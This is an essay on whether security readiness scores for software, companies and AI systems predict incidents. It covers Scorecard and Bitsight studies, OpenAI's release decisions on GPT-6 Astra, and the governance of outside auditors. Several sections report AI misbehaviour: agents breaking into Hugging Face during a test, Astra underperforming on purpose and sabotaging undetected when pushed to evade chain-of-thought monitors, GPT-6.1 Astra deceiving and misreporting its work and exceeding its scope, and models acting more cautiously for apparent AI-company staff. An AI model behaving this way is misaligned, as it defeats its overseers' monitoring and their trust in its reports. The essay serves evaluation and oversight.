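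A well-run project may have more reported vulnerabilities because more people look for them. On average, the packages in the sample had 72 million downloads and 427 other packages that directly depended on them. Popular projects attract researchers and attackers, and they may also have enough developers to review code and maintain it regularly, both of which raise the score. Code review can also uncover flaws that would go unnoticed in a neglected project.

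Public databases also miss many vulnerabilities. Zahan and colleagues cite a study that found 1,047 vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, a medical-records system that had only 11 public CVE entries at the time. As with the two audits of Private Processing, the number of findings partly depends on how hard people looked.

Timing could have distorted the result too. Some checks covered only the previous 90 days, but the vulnerability counts covered each package's whole life. If a project introduced code review after a serious flaw, the study would pair its improved score with the old flaw. Because every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability, the study also can't show whether a high score makes a first vulnerability less likely. Cisco and the US National Science Foundation funded the work.

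### What later studies of Scorecard found

*Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) found the opposite in 146,951 npm packages, where projects with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities. It counted vulnerabilities still open when Scorecard measured the projects, including those in other software that a project depends on. It also accounted for a project's size, age, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies.

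The size of the difference in vulnerabilities is unclear. By the study's interpretation, its regression shows 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point of score. In a comparison of projects scoring above the median with similar projects below it, the difference was 1.9, but the abstract gives 5.2. According to the abstract, high-scoring projects also fixed vulnerable dependencies 216.8 days faster, but in the matched comparison they were 74.7 days slower. The abstract may describe a different draft, since it counts 11 Scorecard metrics and the text counts 12.

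A more basic problem is that the outcome came from Scorecard's own vulnerability check, which also counts towards the total score. In OpenSSF's sample project, ten open vulnerabilities alone would lower the total by nearly a point. Part of the association between scores and vulnerabilities therefore comes from how the score is calculated. Zahan and colleagues had removed the check from their models of individual practices for this reason. The later study's results for individual practices are more informative than its result for the total score. They still associate code review with more vulnerabilities, which the study attributes to better detection.

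*AgOSS* (2026) shows that a project's size can mislead in the other direction. It compared 55 agricultural software repositories with 11 others. The agricultural projects had a lower median score, 3.3 against 5.2, but fewer vulnerabilities. They also used fewer outside packages, and the number of vulnerabilities per package didn't differ between the groups. A buyer who looked only at the total number of vulnerabilities could conclude that the projects with weaker practices were safer.

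### Rating companies from the outside

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, which is unrelated to the OpenSSF project, sell security ratings of whole companies. They base these mainly on what anyone can observe from outside, such as outdated software, misconfigured servers and spam from a company's network. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* describes Bitsight's rating as a daily number from 250 to 900, where higher is better.

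*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, a 2015 paper by Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, was an early test of whether such observations can predict breaches. The researchers collected 258 measurements of organisations' networks. Some described poor management, such as mail servers that would forward anyone's messages. Others came from blacklists of addresses that had sent spam, hosted phishing pages or scanned other networks. The researchers trained a model on these measurements and more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from August 2013 to December 2014. They took the management measurements before the incidents, so a breach couldn't have caused the poor management used to predict it.

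At one setting, the model flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those that didn't. Because incidents are rare, most warnings at these rates would be false. The researchers' table of networks had 2.6 million owners. If 1,000 of them had a reported incident, the model would give 900 correct warnings and about 260,000 false ones, or one correct warning in every 290. Some of the warnings counted as false might be for breaches that nobody reported, since Liu and colleagues believe that incidents are vastly under-reported. Even so, warnings this unreliable are better suited to choosing which organisations to examine than to deciding which to reject.

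The researchers sometimes used measurements for a network belonging to someone other than the victim. For the defacement of the Mansfield, Ohio, city website, for example, they used measurements for the whole network of Linode, the company that hosted the site. Leaving out such cases would have made the sample too small. Two of the seven authors worked at QuadMetrics, a cyber-risk company, and so had a commercial interest in showing that prediction works.

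### Bitsight ratings and insurance claims

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan had a better record of outcomes in the incident reports that its clients file to claim on their cyber insurance. In October 2022, its study *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* compared these reports with Bitsight ratings for about 12,000 organisations. It took each rating at the start of a year between 2018 and 2021 and counted the incidents during that year. The incident rate was 2.35%, or about 375 incidents over almost 16,000 company-years.

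| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, relative to the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

Companies in the lowest band were nearly five times as likely to have an incident as those in the highest. That difference is valuable to an insurer pricing thousands of policies, but much less decisive for judging a single company. Every other band had a higher incident rate than the top band, so the top band's rate must have been below the overall 2.35%, and the lowest band's rate below 4.8 × 2.35% = 11.3%. So even among the worst-rated companies, more than 88% had no recorded incident in a given year.

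The overall rating also correlated less strongly with incidents than four of its components did: how fast a company patches its systems, whether its desktop software is current, whether its mobile software is current, and whether its devices run potentially unwanted programs. The rating did worse because Bitsight gave those four components little weight. Similarly, in the ProofAgent study, Evaluation alone ordered the agents better than the total did. But some of the leading components may rank high by chance, since Marsh McLennan ranked 13 components on the same few hundred incidents. Bitsight planned to use the results to revise its rating, which would then need testing on new incidents.

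The study covers only companies that bought cyber insurance through Marsh McLennan, and only incidents that they reported to the insurer. Both companies also had an interest in the result. Bitsight sells the ratings and distributes the paper, which recommends its data to insurers and their customers. Marsh McLennan didn't give Bitsight access to the claims, which made it harder for Bitsight to influence the analysis, but the data are private, so outsiders can't check them. Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study*, a short summary for customers, says that the study compared 365,000 organisations. Bitsight supplied ratings for that many, but Marsh McLennan could match only about one in 30 of them with its insurance records.

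Technical measurements leave out attackers' reasons for choosing a particular organisation. An organisation's risk can rise after an international dispute even if its computers, and therefore its rating, stay the same. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to look for clues about attackers' motives in political news.

### Predicting a breach and preventing one

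Marsh McLennan concludes that poor performance on Bitsight's measures increased the risk of an incident, and recommends reducing that risk by fixing the measured weaknesses. The advice is sensible, but the study shows only a correlation. A company that patches quickly may also train its staff, keep good backups and employ more security specialists. If those other practices prevent most incidents, a company that improves only its patching could get a better rating but little extra protection.

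Such correlations can also make security look harmful. *STRisk* (2024), a study of breach risk, cites research by Sen and Borle that found higher spending on IT security was associated with a higher risk of a data breach. The spending is unlikely to have caused the breaches. Companies that hold valuable data probably attract more attacks and spend more on security for that reason. Correlations that favour the score should be treated with the same caution.

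*Assumptions to Evidence* matched similar projects to try to get closer to cause and effect. But matching can account only for what the researchers measured, which didn't include the developers' expertise or the project's resources. They also observed each project at a single point in time, so they couldn't tell whether good practices came before the low vulnerability count.

A randomised trial could settle the question. Researchers would help a randomly chosen half of a group of companies to improve on the measures behind the rating, then compare claims in the two halves. If the help cut the yearly incident rate by a quarter, from 2.35% to 1.76%, the researchers would need to follow about 9,000 companies in each half for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could instead follow companies whose ratings change and compare them with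 similar companies whose ratings don't, but whatever prompted the change could also affect the risk.

### Whether AI scores could pass the same test

The company studies could find a pattern because they had comparable measurements for thousands of organisations, incident records from a separate source, and measures that kept the same meaning throughout the study. AI systems only partly meet these conditions.

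RiskRubric's first version covered a little over 150 models. If those models had incidents at the same rate as the insured companies, there would be three or four incidents a year, far too few to compare A-rated models with B-rated ones. The actual rate for AI models could be much higher or lower, but nobody can estimate it well without better records.

The tools that agents use are a more promising subject. PointGuard AI has graded more than 36,000 MCP servers, and researchers could check which of them later appear in public vulnerability databases. Popularity would again confound the results. It makes up 20% of the grade, and more people examine popular servers, so those servers would tend to have both better grades and more reported vulnerabilities.

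AI security breaches are harder to record than conventional ones. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction and leaks an email, its user may not notice. That may be one reason OWASP's incident data contain so few prompt injections. Until reporting improves, a product with no recorded incidents could be well defended, little used or already compromised without anyone knowing. Reports would also need to identify the exact model version and the tools it could use, or researchers couldn't match an incident with the score that was supposed to predict it.

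Scoring rules are changing quickly, and even Scorecard's haven't been fully stable. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) found an average score of 3.5 out of 10 across 3,248 repositories, and attributed the low marks for vulnerabilities to an upgrade that began to count flaws in dependencies. RiskRubric's second version changes both the dimensions and the weights, so researchers can't simply pool its grades with the old ones. They could recalculate old scores under the new rules if scanners kept the raw results, as version 2 requires. But if the new rules need a measurement that nobody took, someone would have to test the old model again, and its developer may have withdrawn it.

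## Release decisions without a total score: GPT-6 Astra and outside auditors

OpenAI doesn't combine its safety results into a total score when it decides whether to release a model. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, sets separate capability thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that crosses one threshold needs stronger safeguards, even if it poses little risk in the other categories. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, and then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

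### Why Astra was rated Critical

In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them.
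- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Since one condition is enough, a poor result on the other can't offset it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control of a well-protected operating system.

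The expert-led tests are better evidence than the perfect ExploitBench score, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and the benchmark covers only known ones. The published examples come from browsers and an operating system, so outsiders can't verify that Astra could do the same to "many" critical systems. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole instead of comparing one figure with a cut-off. If OpenAI was too cautious, the main harm was delay and inconvenience, whereas underrating a dangerous model would have meant releasing it with weaker safeguards.

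### What the rating required

A Critical model needs safeguards against misuse and against its own unauthorised harmful actions. The danger of unauthorised actions begins during development. That summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August.

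According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the new controls included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything the model did. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. It tests whether a model does what people intend and stays within its permissions.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. That leaves 8.5% for other safeguards, such as classifiers that check for signs of abuse and stricter limits on accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

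OpenAI also limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Because users had different permissions, a single readiness score would have to specify which set of permissions it covered.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may also interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. When this happens, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the programming interface (API) will stop.

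To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used honeypots, bait that a model would attack only if it strayed from its assigned task. In a simulation based on the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after the bait in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran this test itself, without cyber safeguards, and cautions that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions rather than in normal use. Astra's result is therefore limited evidence of how it behaves in other settings.

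### Released despite a decline in one area

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it reported results area by area. Astra was better than Sol at resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection, staying within its authorised scope and handling harmful requests. But it had declined in monitorability, which is how well people or software can detect a model's bad behaviour, in this case by reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works).

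Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

This decline matters beyond the result itself because chain-of-thought monitoring is also one of OpenAI's safeguards against unauthorised actions. Averaging the results would count monitorability as a separate dimension and leave out its effect on that safeguard.

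OpenAI's reasons for going ahead are plausible. The evasion appeared mainly when testers told the model to evade monitoring, and overall Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol. The monitors also check actions, so they can catch some behaviour that the written reasoning leaves out. But OpenAI doesn't say how much further monitorability could fall before the company would stop a launch.

The release decision also had to cover new uses of the model. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously may read more hostile text and act with less supervision than a chatbot, even if both use the same model.

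### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and how it reported its work to users.

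Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had fixed earlier problems with "laziness" in the new model.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reported improvements | resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, staying within scope | less "laziness" |
| Reported declines | monitorability | honesty about its actions, staying within scope |
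| Decision | released with restricted cyber features | shelved |

If OpenAI had averaged the results, the improvement in laziness would have offset some of the decline in honesty. It instead treated the failures as decisive, much like a hard block in the ProofAgent Index. But the bar Jain mentioned isn't public, and Jain also said that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off", which suggests that OpenAI weighed the results instead of applying a fixed rule.

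OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. The decision may have been based entirely on the test results, but outsiders can't confirm that or check whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard.

OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later GPT-6 versions. It is unclear whether OpenAI has released any model from that work.

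### What the White House accord asks of an auditor

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems
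2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
4. an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The auditor therefore gives an opinion on the company's controls, but does not grade the model or judge whether it should be released.

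A control can operate as intended and still be too weak. If a company designs a classifier to block 80% of harmful requests and the auditor finds that it does, the conclusion is favourable, even though one harmful request in five gets through. The auditor would need a standard to judge whether 80% is enough, and the accord doesn't provide one.

The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so for now they will help write the criteria for their own audits. Under the four layers, the auditor's report goes to the board committee, but the company doesn't have to publish it.

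Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, an auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited result for a general endorsement. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably gain business if her proposals for accreditation and minimum qualifications were adopted. Her criticism is still sound, because the accord's wording leaves those questions open.

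The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, has a broader concern. In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Bogen and her co-authors argue that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. They cite a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit requirement for AI security could fail in the same way if it covered only the model.

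### OpenAI's terms for outside audits

OpenAI published its own terms a few days before the accord. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, lists four areas that outside organisations may examine:

| Area | What the assessors would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety cases | whether evidence supports OpenAI's safety claims about training, testing and deployment |
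| Critical safeguards | how well defences such as jailbreak protection and misalignment monitoring work under realistic conditions |
| Evaluations | OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment |
| Serious incidents | what happened in cases such as the Hugging Face attack |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI and the assessor agree on the scope and record the claims before the work starts, which makes it harder for either to change them after seeing the results. The assessor then decides whether the evidence supports each claim. This is more demanding than checking that a control works as designed, because a safeguard could do so and still let through too many attacks to support a claim that it prevents serious cyber misuse. An assessor who tests only the agreed claims can still miss a danger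 that none of them covers.

The terms also call for transparent methods, qualified and independent assessors, practical recommendations and responsible publication. Assessors are to receive proportionate access, with limits to protect intellectual property and confidential information. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, the assessments may last weeks or months. Because they aren't tied to particular launches, they can go deeper than a rushed pre-release test, but OpenAI could also release a model before the assessors finish.

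In November, OpenAI named the first four organisations to work under the new arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
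- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Most of this work concerns how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. It is relevant to the failures that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but it isn't a full security audit of a product, and none of the four tasks is clearly about Astra's defences against outside attackers.

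### How independent the assessors are

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the actual access is much narrower. She told NPR, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

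These limits could matter more than a shortage of documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because they can get nothing done with a million documents alone. But he also worries that auditors who work alongside employees every day become too friendly to criticise them. Access to staff may therefore help auditors find problems but make it harder for them to report those problems.

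OpenAI also has some control over what outside auditors publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Apollo will publish two reports from its four-month project, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. OpenAI can remove confidential data and some of the evidence, but can't remove a conclusion because it is unfavourable. Readers may not be able to judge a conclusion if the evidence for it is missing.

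Assessors may also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company they assess, as RiskRubric's scanner companies do with their customers. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although Accenture already works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but acknowledges that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

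### Too little time, and models that adapt

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to evaluate Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and, according to NPR, ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames this on the companies' bargaining power and wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

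More time wouldn't solve every problem with the tests. Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An embedded auditor who uses an employee's account could therefore see slightly safer behaviour than the public does. Security audits also have to test more than the model alone, and Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says results vary more when evaluators test a complete system or a group of agents.

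### When the auditor becomes a way in

Giving auditors more access can make a system less secure. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, warns that every new route into a model is an opportunity for theft, espionage or misuse. Bug.hr's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora* reports that some of the biggest risks RUSI found are familiar, such as stolen or badly handled login details, users with too many privileges, and access that nobody properly revokes.

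RUSI proposes an access-risk matrix that compares each type of access with different threats. The small version below is invented to show how such a matrix could work.

| What the auditor can use | If someone steals the auditor's login | If nobody revokes access after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The public model through an API | the thief can do little more than a paying user | little added risk |
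| A model without safeguards through an API | the thief can misuse it until the developer cuts off access | the risk continues |
| A downloaded copy of the model | the thief may be able to copy it and keep it permanently | revoking the login doesn't remove the copy |

The middle row resembles METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI gave METR API access to a version without guardrails. Someone who stole that kind of access to a model with Astra's cyber capabilities could do much more damage than someone who stole an ordinary account.

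A developer can reduce some of these risks without making the audit less thorough, for example by giving the auditor login details that expire when the work ends. Withholding the unguarded model also reduces risk, but then the auditor can't measure what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

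## Arguments for and against a single number

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without adding up its test results. Most other schemes do produce a total.

| Scheme | What it judges | How it combines results | What can block a release | How it shows uncertainty | Who judges | Known evidence from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AIVSS | one finding in an agent | CVSS score, raised for the agent's abilities and lowered for safeguards | nothing in the formula | severity bands | an assessor | none |
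| RiskRubric, version 1 | a model | six weighted dimensions, then a letter | nothing, unless the buyer sets a minimum | letter grades | Noma Security's automated engine | none |
| LLM Readiness Harness | an application | weighted mean | policy violations | a list of missing measurements | automatic tests | none |
| ProofAgent Index | an agent and its governance | weighted geometric mean | hard blocks or missing evidence | bands and an "incomplete" label | language models | 12 configurations in simulated conversations |
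| OpenSSF Scorecard | a software project | weighted mean | nothing | leaves out checks without a result | an automated program | studies that conflict |
| Bitsight rating | a company | weighted components | not a release test | a plain number | Bitsight | insurance records, with 4.8 times the incident rate in the lowest band |
| OpenAI's Astra decisions | a model and its safeguards | no total | a bad enough result in one area | caveats in the text | OpenAI | none |

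The two schemes that researchers have compared with real vulnerabilities or incidents, Scorecard and Bitsight, have no hard blocks. Nobody appears to have checked the schemes with hard blocks against real incidents. Few schemes give a range of scores, although one benchmark for online shops gives the lowest and highest scores that the evidence allows.

### The case for one number

A company either releases a system or holds it back, so somebody has to reduce the findings to a yes or a no. Supporters of a single number argue that a formula is a more open way to do this than a meeting, where one person may care most about privacy and another about the launch date, and the minutes may record only the outcome. Bousetouane adds that the evidence is usually split between departments. Technical teams have test scores and governance teams have checklists, but the person who decides on the release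 has nothing that combines the two.

A published formula also lets outsiders find mistakes. Bousetouane published the index's formula and every dimension score, so anyone can recompute the totals and see that the Evaluation score alone separated passing agents from failing ones better than the whole index did. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in this way.

Boards and buyers also can't read every finding. In an example from Reavis, a developer asks to put a new model into a customer chatbot. The security team checks the model's scorecard against the company's minimums for reliability and privacy, and adds monitoring if the transparency score is low. Reavis argues that a team working this way helps developers instead of holding them up. That is plausible, since few teams could read the transcripts of a thousand test prompts for every model. But every step in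 the example uses the score for a single dimension, so the team never needs the overall letter grade.

The last argument for a single number is that it shows whether a product is improving. This works if the tests, weights and testers stay the same, as they did when Trail of Bits checked Meta's fixes to Private Processing.

Economists have had the same dispute about indices that rank countries. In 2008, the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook on composite indicators, which combine measures of something broad, such as competitiveness, into one figure. According to the handbook, a composite is easier to interpret than many separate indicators, can track progress, and helps the public hold governments to account. It can also hide a serious failing in one dimension, be used to justify a policy that somebody already wanted, and leave out whatever is hard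 to measure. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles, 2022) quotes an earlier OECD paper, which predicted that people would keep building such indices, despite their many deficiencies, because they are useful.

The handbook describes two camps. Aggregators believe that a single summary number captures something real and gets the attention of the media and policymakers. Non-aggregators prefer to stop at a good set of separate indicators, because they consider any weighting arbitrary. The handbook doesn't settle the dispute. It says that no objective method exists for choosing weights, but that this doesn't rule out a single number if the builders state their aims, publish the whole process and test the result.

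That only partly supports a readiness score, because the handbook treats composite indicators as a way to start a discussion, and discussion usually stops once a release threshold has been applied. If a country drops three places in an index, its government has time to investigate why, but a system that scores just above the threshold may be released to users the same day.

### Whether a total improves decisions

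Researchers could directly test how a single score affects release decisions by giving the same audits to two groups of release committees, with a total score for one group and only the findings for the other. They would then compare how many systems that attackers could break each group approved. There appears to be no such experiment.

The indirect evidence favours scores that somebody has checked. Eight to Late's 2009 blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* argues that simple linear models, which add up weighted factors, can beat intuition, provided that somebody checks their predictions against what happens. It criticises the common use of risk scores without this check.

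Most AI readiness scores haven't been shown to predict incidents, so the argument that formulas beat intuition doesn't yet apply to them. Intuition hasn't been shown to predict incidents either. OpenAI's judgement about GPT-6.1 Astra may have been excellent, but the model was never released to the public, so nobody will learn how it would have behaved after release.

### An attacker needs only one way in

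An average suits harms that occur at random, but it is less suited to attackers, who look for the weakest point. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make this point about probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for systems such as machines. Unlike machine parts, terrorists can gather information and compare their options before they act. Brown and Cox conclude that the method is generally unjustified for terrorism.

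The same difference matters for an AI system. Suppose attackers can target an agent by four routes, with success rates of 2%, 2%, 2% and 50%.

| | Average success rate | Success rate of an attacker who knows the best route |
|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 14% | 50% |
| After closing the three 2% routes | 12.5% | 50% |
| After cutting the 50% route to 10% | 4% | 10% |

An average success rate of 14% across the four attack routes is accurate for an attacker who picks a route at random, but far too low for one who has read about the weakest route. Closing the other three routes would lower the average without stopping the informed attacker.

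The best reply is to block the release whenever any route is above, say, 20%, so the developers would have to repair the fourth route first. I think this reply works for weaknesses that the auditors have found and measured.

An average can hide a serious flaw behind good results elsewhere. A single score set by the worst finding avoids this problem, but it misses attack routes nobody tested and chains of minor flaws that the auditors didn't record as separate findings. A list of separate scores misses these too. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a plain average, but not to prefer several numbers to one.

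### What Cox found about risk matrices

Many organisations rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these grids and found four limitations:

- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different size.
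- It can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.
- Its categories are not a sound basis for dividing money between countermeasures.
- Its inputs and outputs need subjective interpretation, so two users can give opposite ratings to the same risks.

The second limitation is worst when likely risks tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. According to Cox, a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

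In an invented example, a matrix rates a finding low if an attack's chance of success and the harm it would cause are both below 50, medium if only one is above 50, and high if both are. Multiplying the chance by the harm gives the expected harm of one attempt.

| Finding | Chance of success | Harm, from 0 to 100 | Expected harm | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35 | 14.0 | low |
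| B | 30% | 45 | 13.5 | low |
| C | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | medium |
| D | 5% | 70 | 3.5 | medium |

Both medium findings have about a quarter of the expected harm of the low ones. A team that followed the ratings would repair C and D first and get every pair the matrix distinguishes in the wrong order, whereas a random order would get about half of those pairs right.

This pattern of risks is quite common, as Eight to Late (2009) points out in explaining Cox's paper, and it seems likely in AI security too. Many people can get a chatbot to say something silly, but few can build an attack like the one that gave CAISI's testers control of a ChatGPT Agent session.

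Practitioners can introduce further errors when they draw a risk matrix. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, reports that most papers in one review of risk matrices coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. There is no scientific method for setting the ranges for its rows and columns, and many practitioners copy those in their company's guidelines.

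Cox's criticism applies to readiness scores because many of them start from ratings of this kind, such as the severities NCC Group gave its findings in Private Processing.

However, this criticism applies to coarse categories, not to single numbers in general. Expected harm is also a single number, and in the example it ranks the findings better than the matrix does. But somebody has to estimate the harm, and as Cox notes, nobody can classify severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. Where testers have measured an attack success rate, they should at least keep the percentage instead of turning it into "likely" or "unlikely".

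### Decimals, bands and ranges

A score with a decimal place looks more exact than most tests can justify. Suppose one model resists 180 of 200 adversarial prompts and another resists 172, for scores of 90.0 and 86.0. Even if the prompts were a random sample of all possible attacks, the 95% range would run from about 85 to 93 for the first model and about 81 to 90 for the second. The difference could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, testers would need about 1,000 prompts for each model.

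The usual answer to false precision is to report bands, such as letter grades or words like "critical", which don't distinguish 90.0 from 90.4. But bands have Cox's first limitation, since every score within a band gets the same rating. They also make a tiny difference at a boundary look large. If a B starts at 80, models scoring 79.9 and 80.1 get different letters.

A range is more informative than a single number because a reader can see whether the threshold falls inside it. If it does, further testing is sensible. However, a range based only on the number of prompts would be too narrow, since the score also depends on choices about what to measure, how to scale it and how to combine the results. The handbook recommends recalculating an index with other reasonable choices and publishing the resulting range.

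The hypothetical agent described earlier scores 95, 90 and 90 on three dimensions but only 20 for resistance to prompt injection, while the second system scores 74, 74, 74 and 73. With equal weights, both pass a release threshold of 70, but another designer might choose different weights.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 73.75 | 73.75 |
| Lowest and highest mean with any weights | 20 to 95 | 73 to 74 |
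| Share of all possible weightings that pass | 66% | 100% |

The last row treats every set of weights as equally likely. The first system fails when prompt injection has enough weight to pull the mean below 70, which happens in 50/75 × 50/70 × 50/70 = 34% of cases. The second system passes whatever the weights. Real designers would rule out extreme weights, which would narrow the first system's range, but its result would still depend on the weights chosen.

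False precision is therefore the easiest objection to answer. A computer can do the calculation in a few seconds, but none of the schemes in the comparison table routinely publishes such a calculation for its weights.

### Working on the score

When a release depends on a single number, the people who want the release have a reason to raise that number in the easiest way they can. There appears to be no well-documented case of a company gaming a security readiness score. The handbook gives only a general warning that people may misuse composite indicators. The lack of cases isn't very reassuring, because most readiness scores are new and a company that had tuned its system to one would have little reason to announce it.

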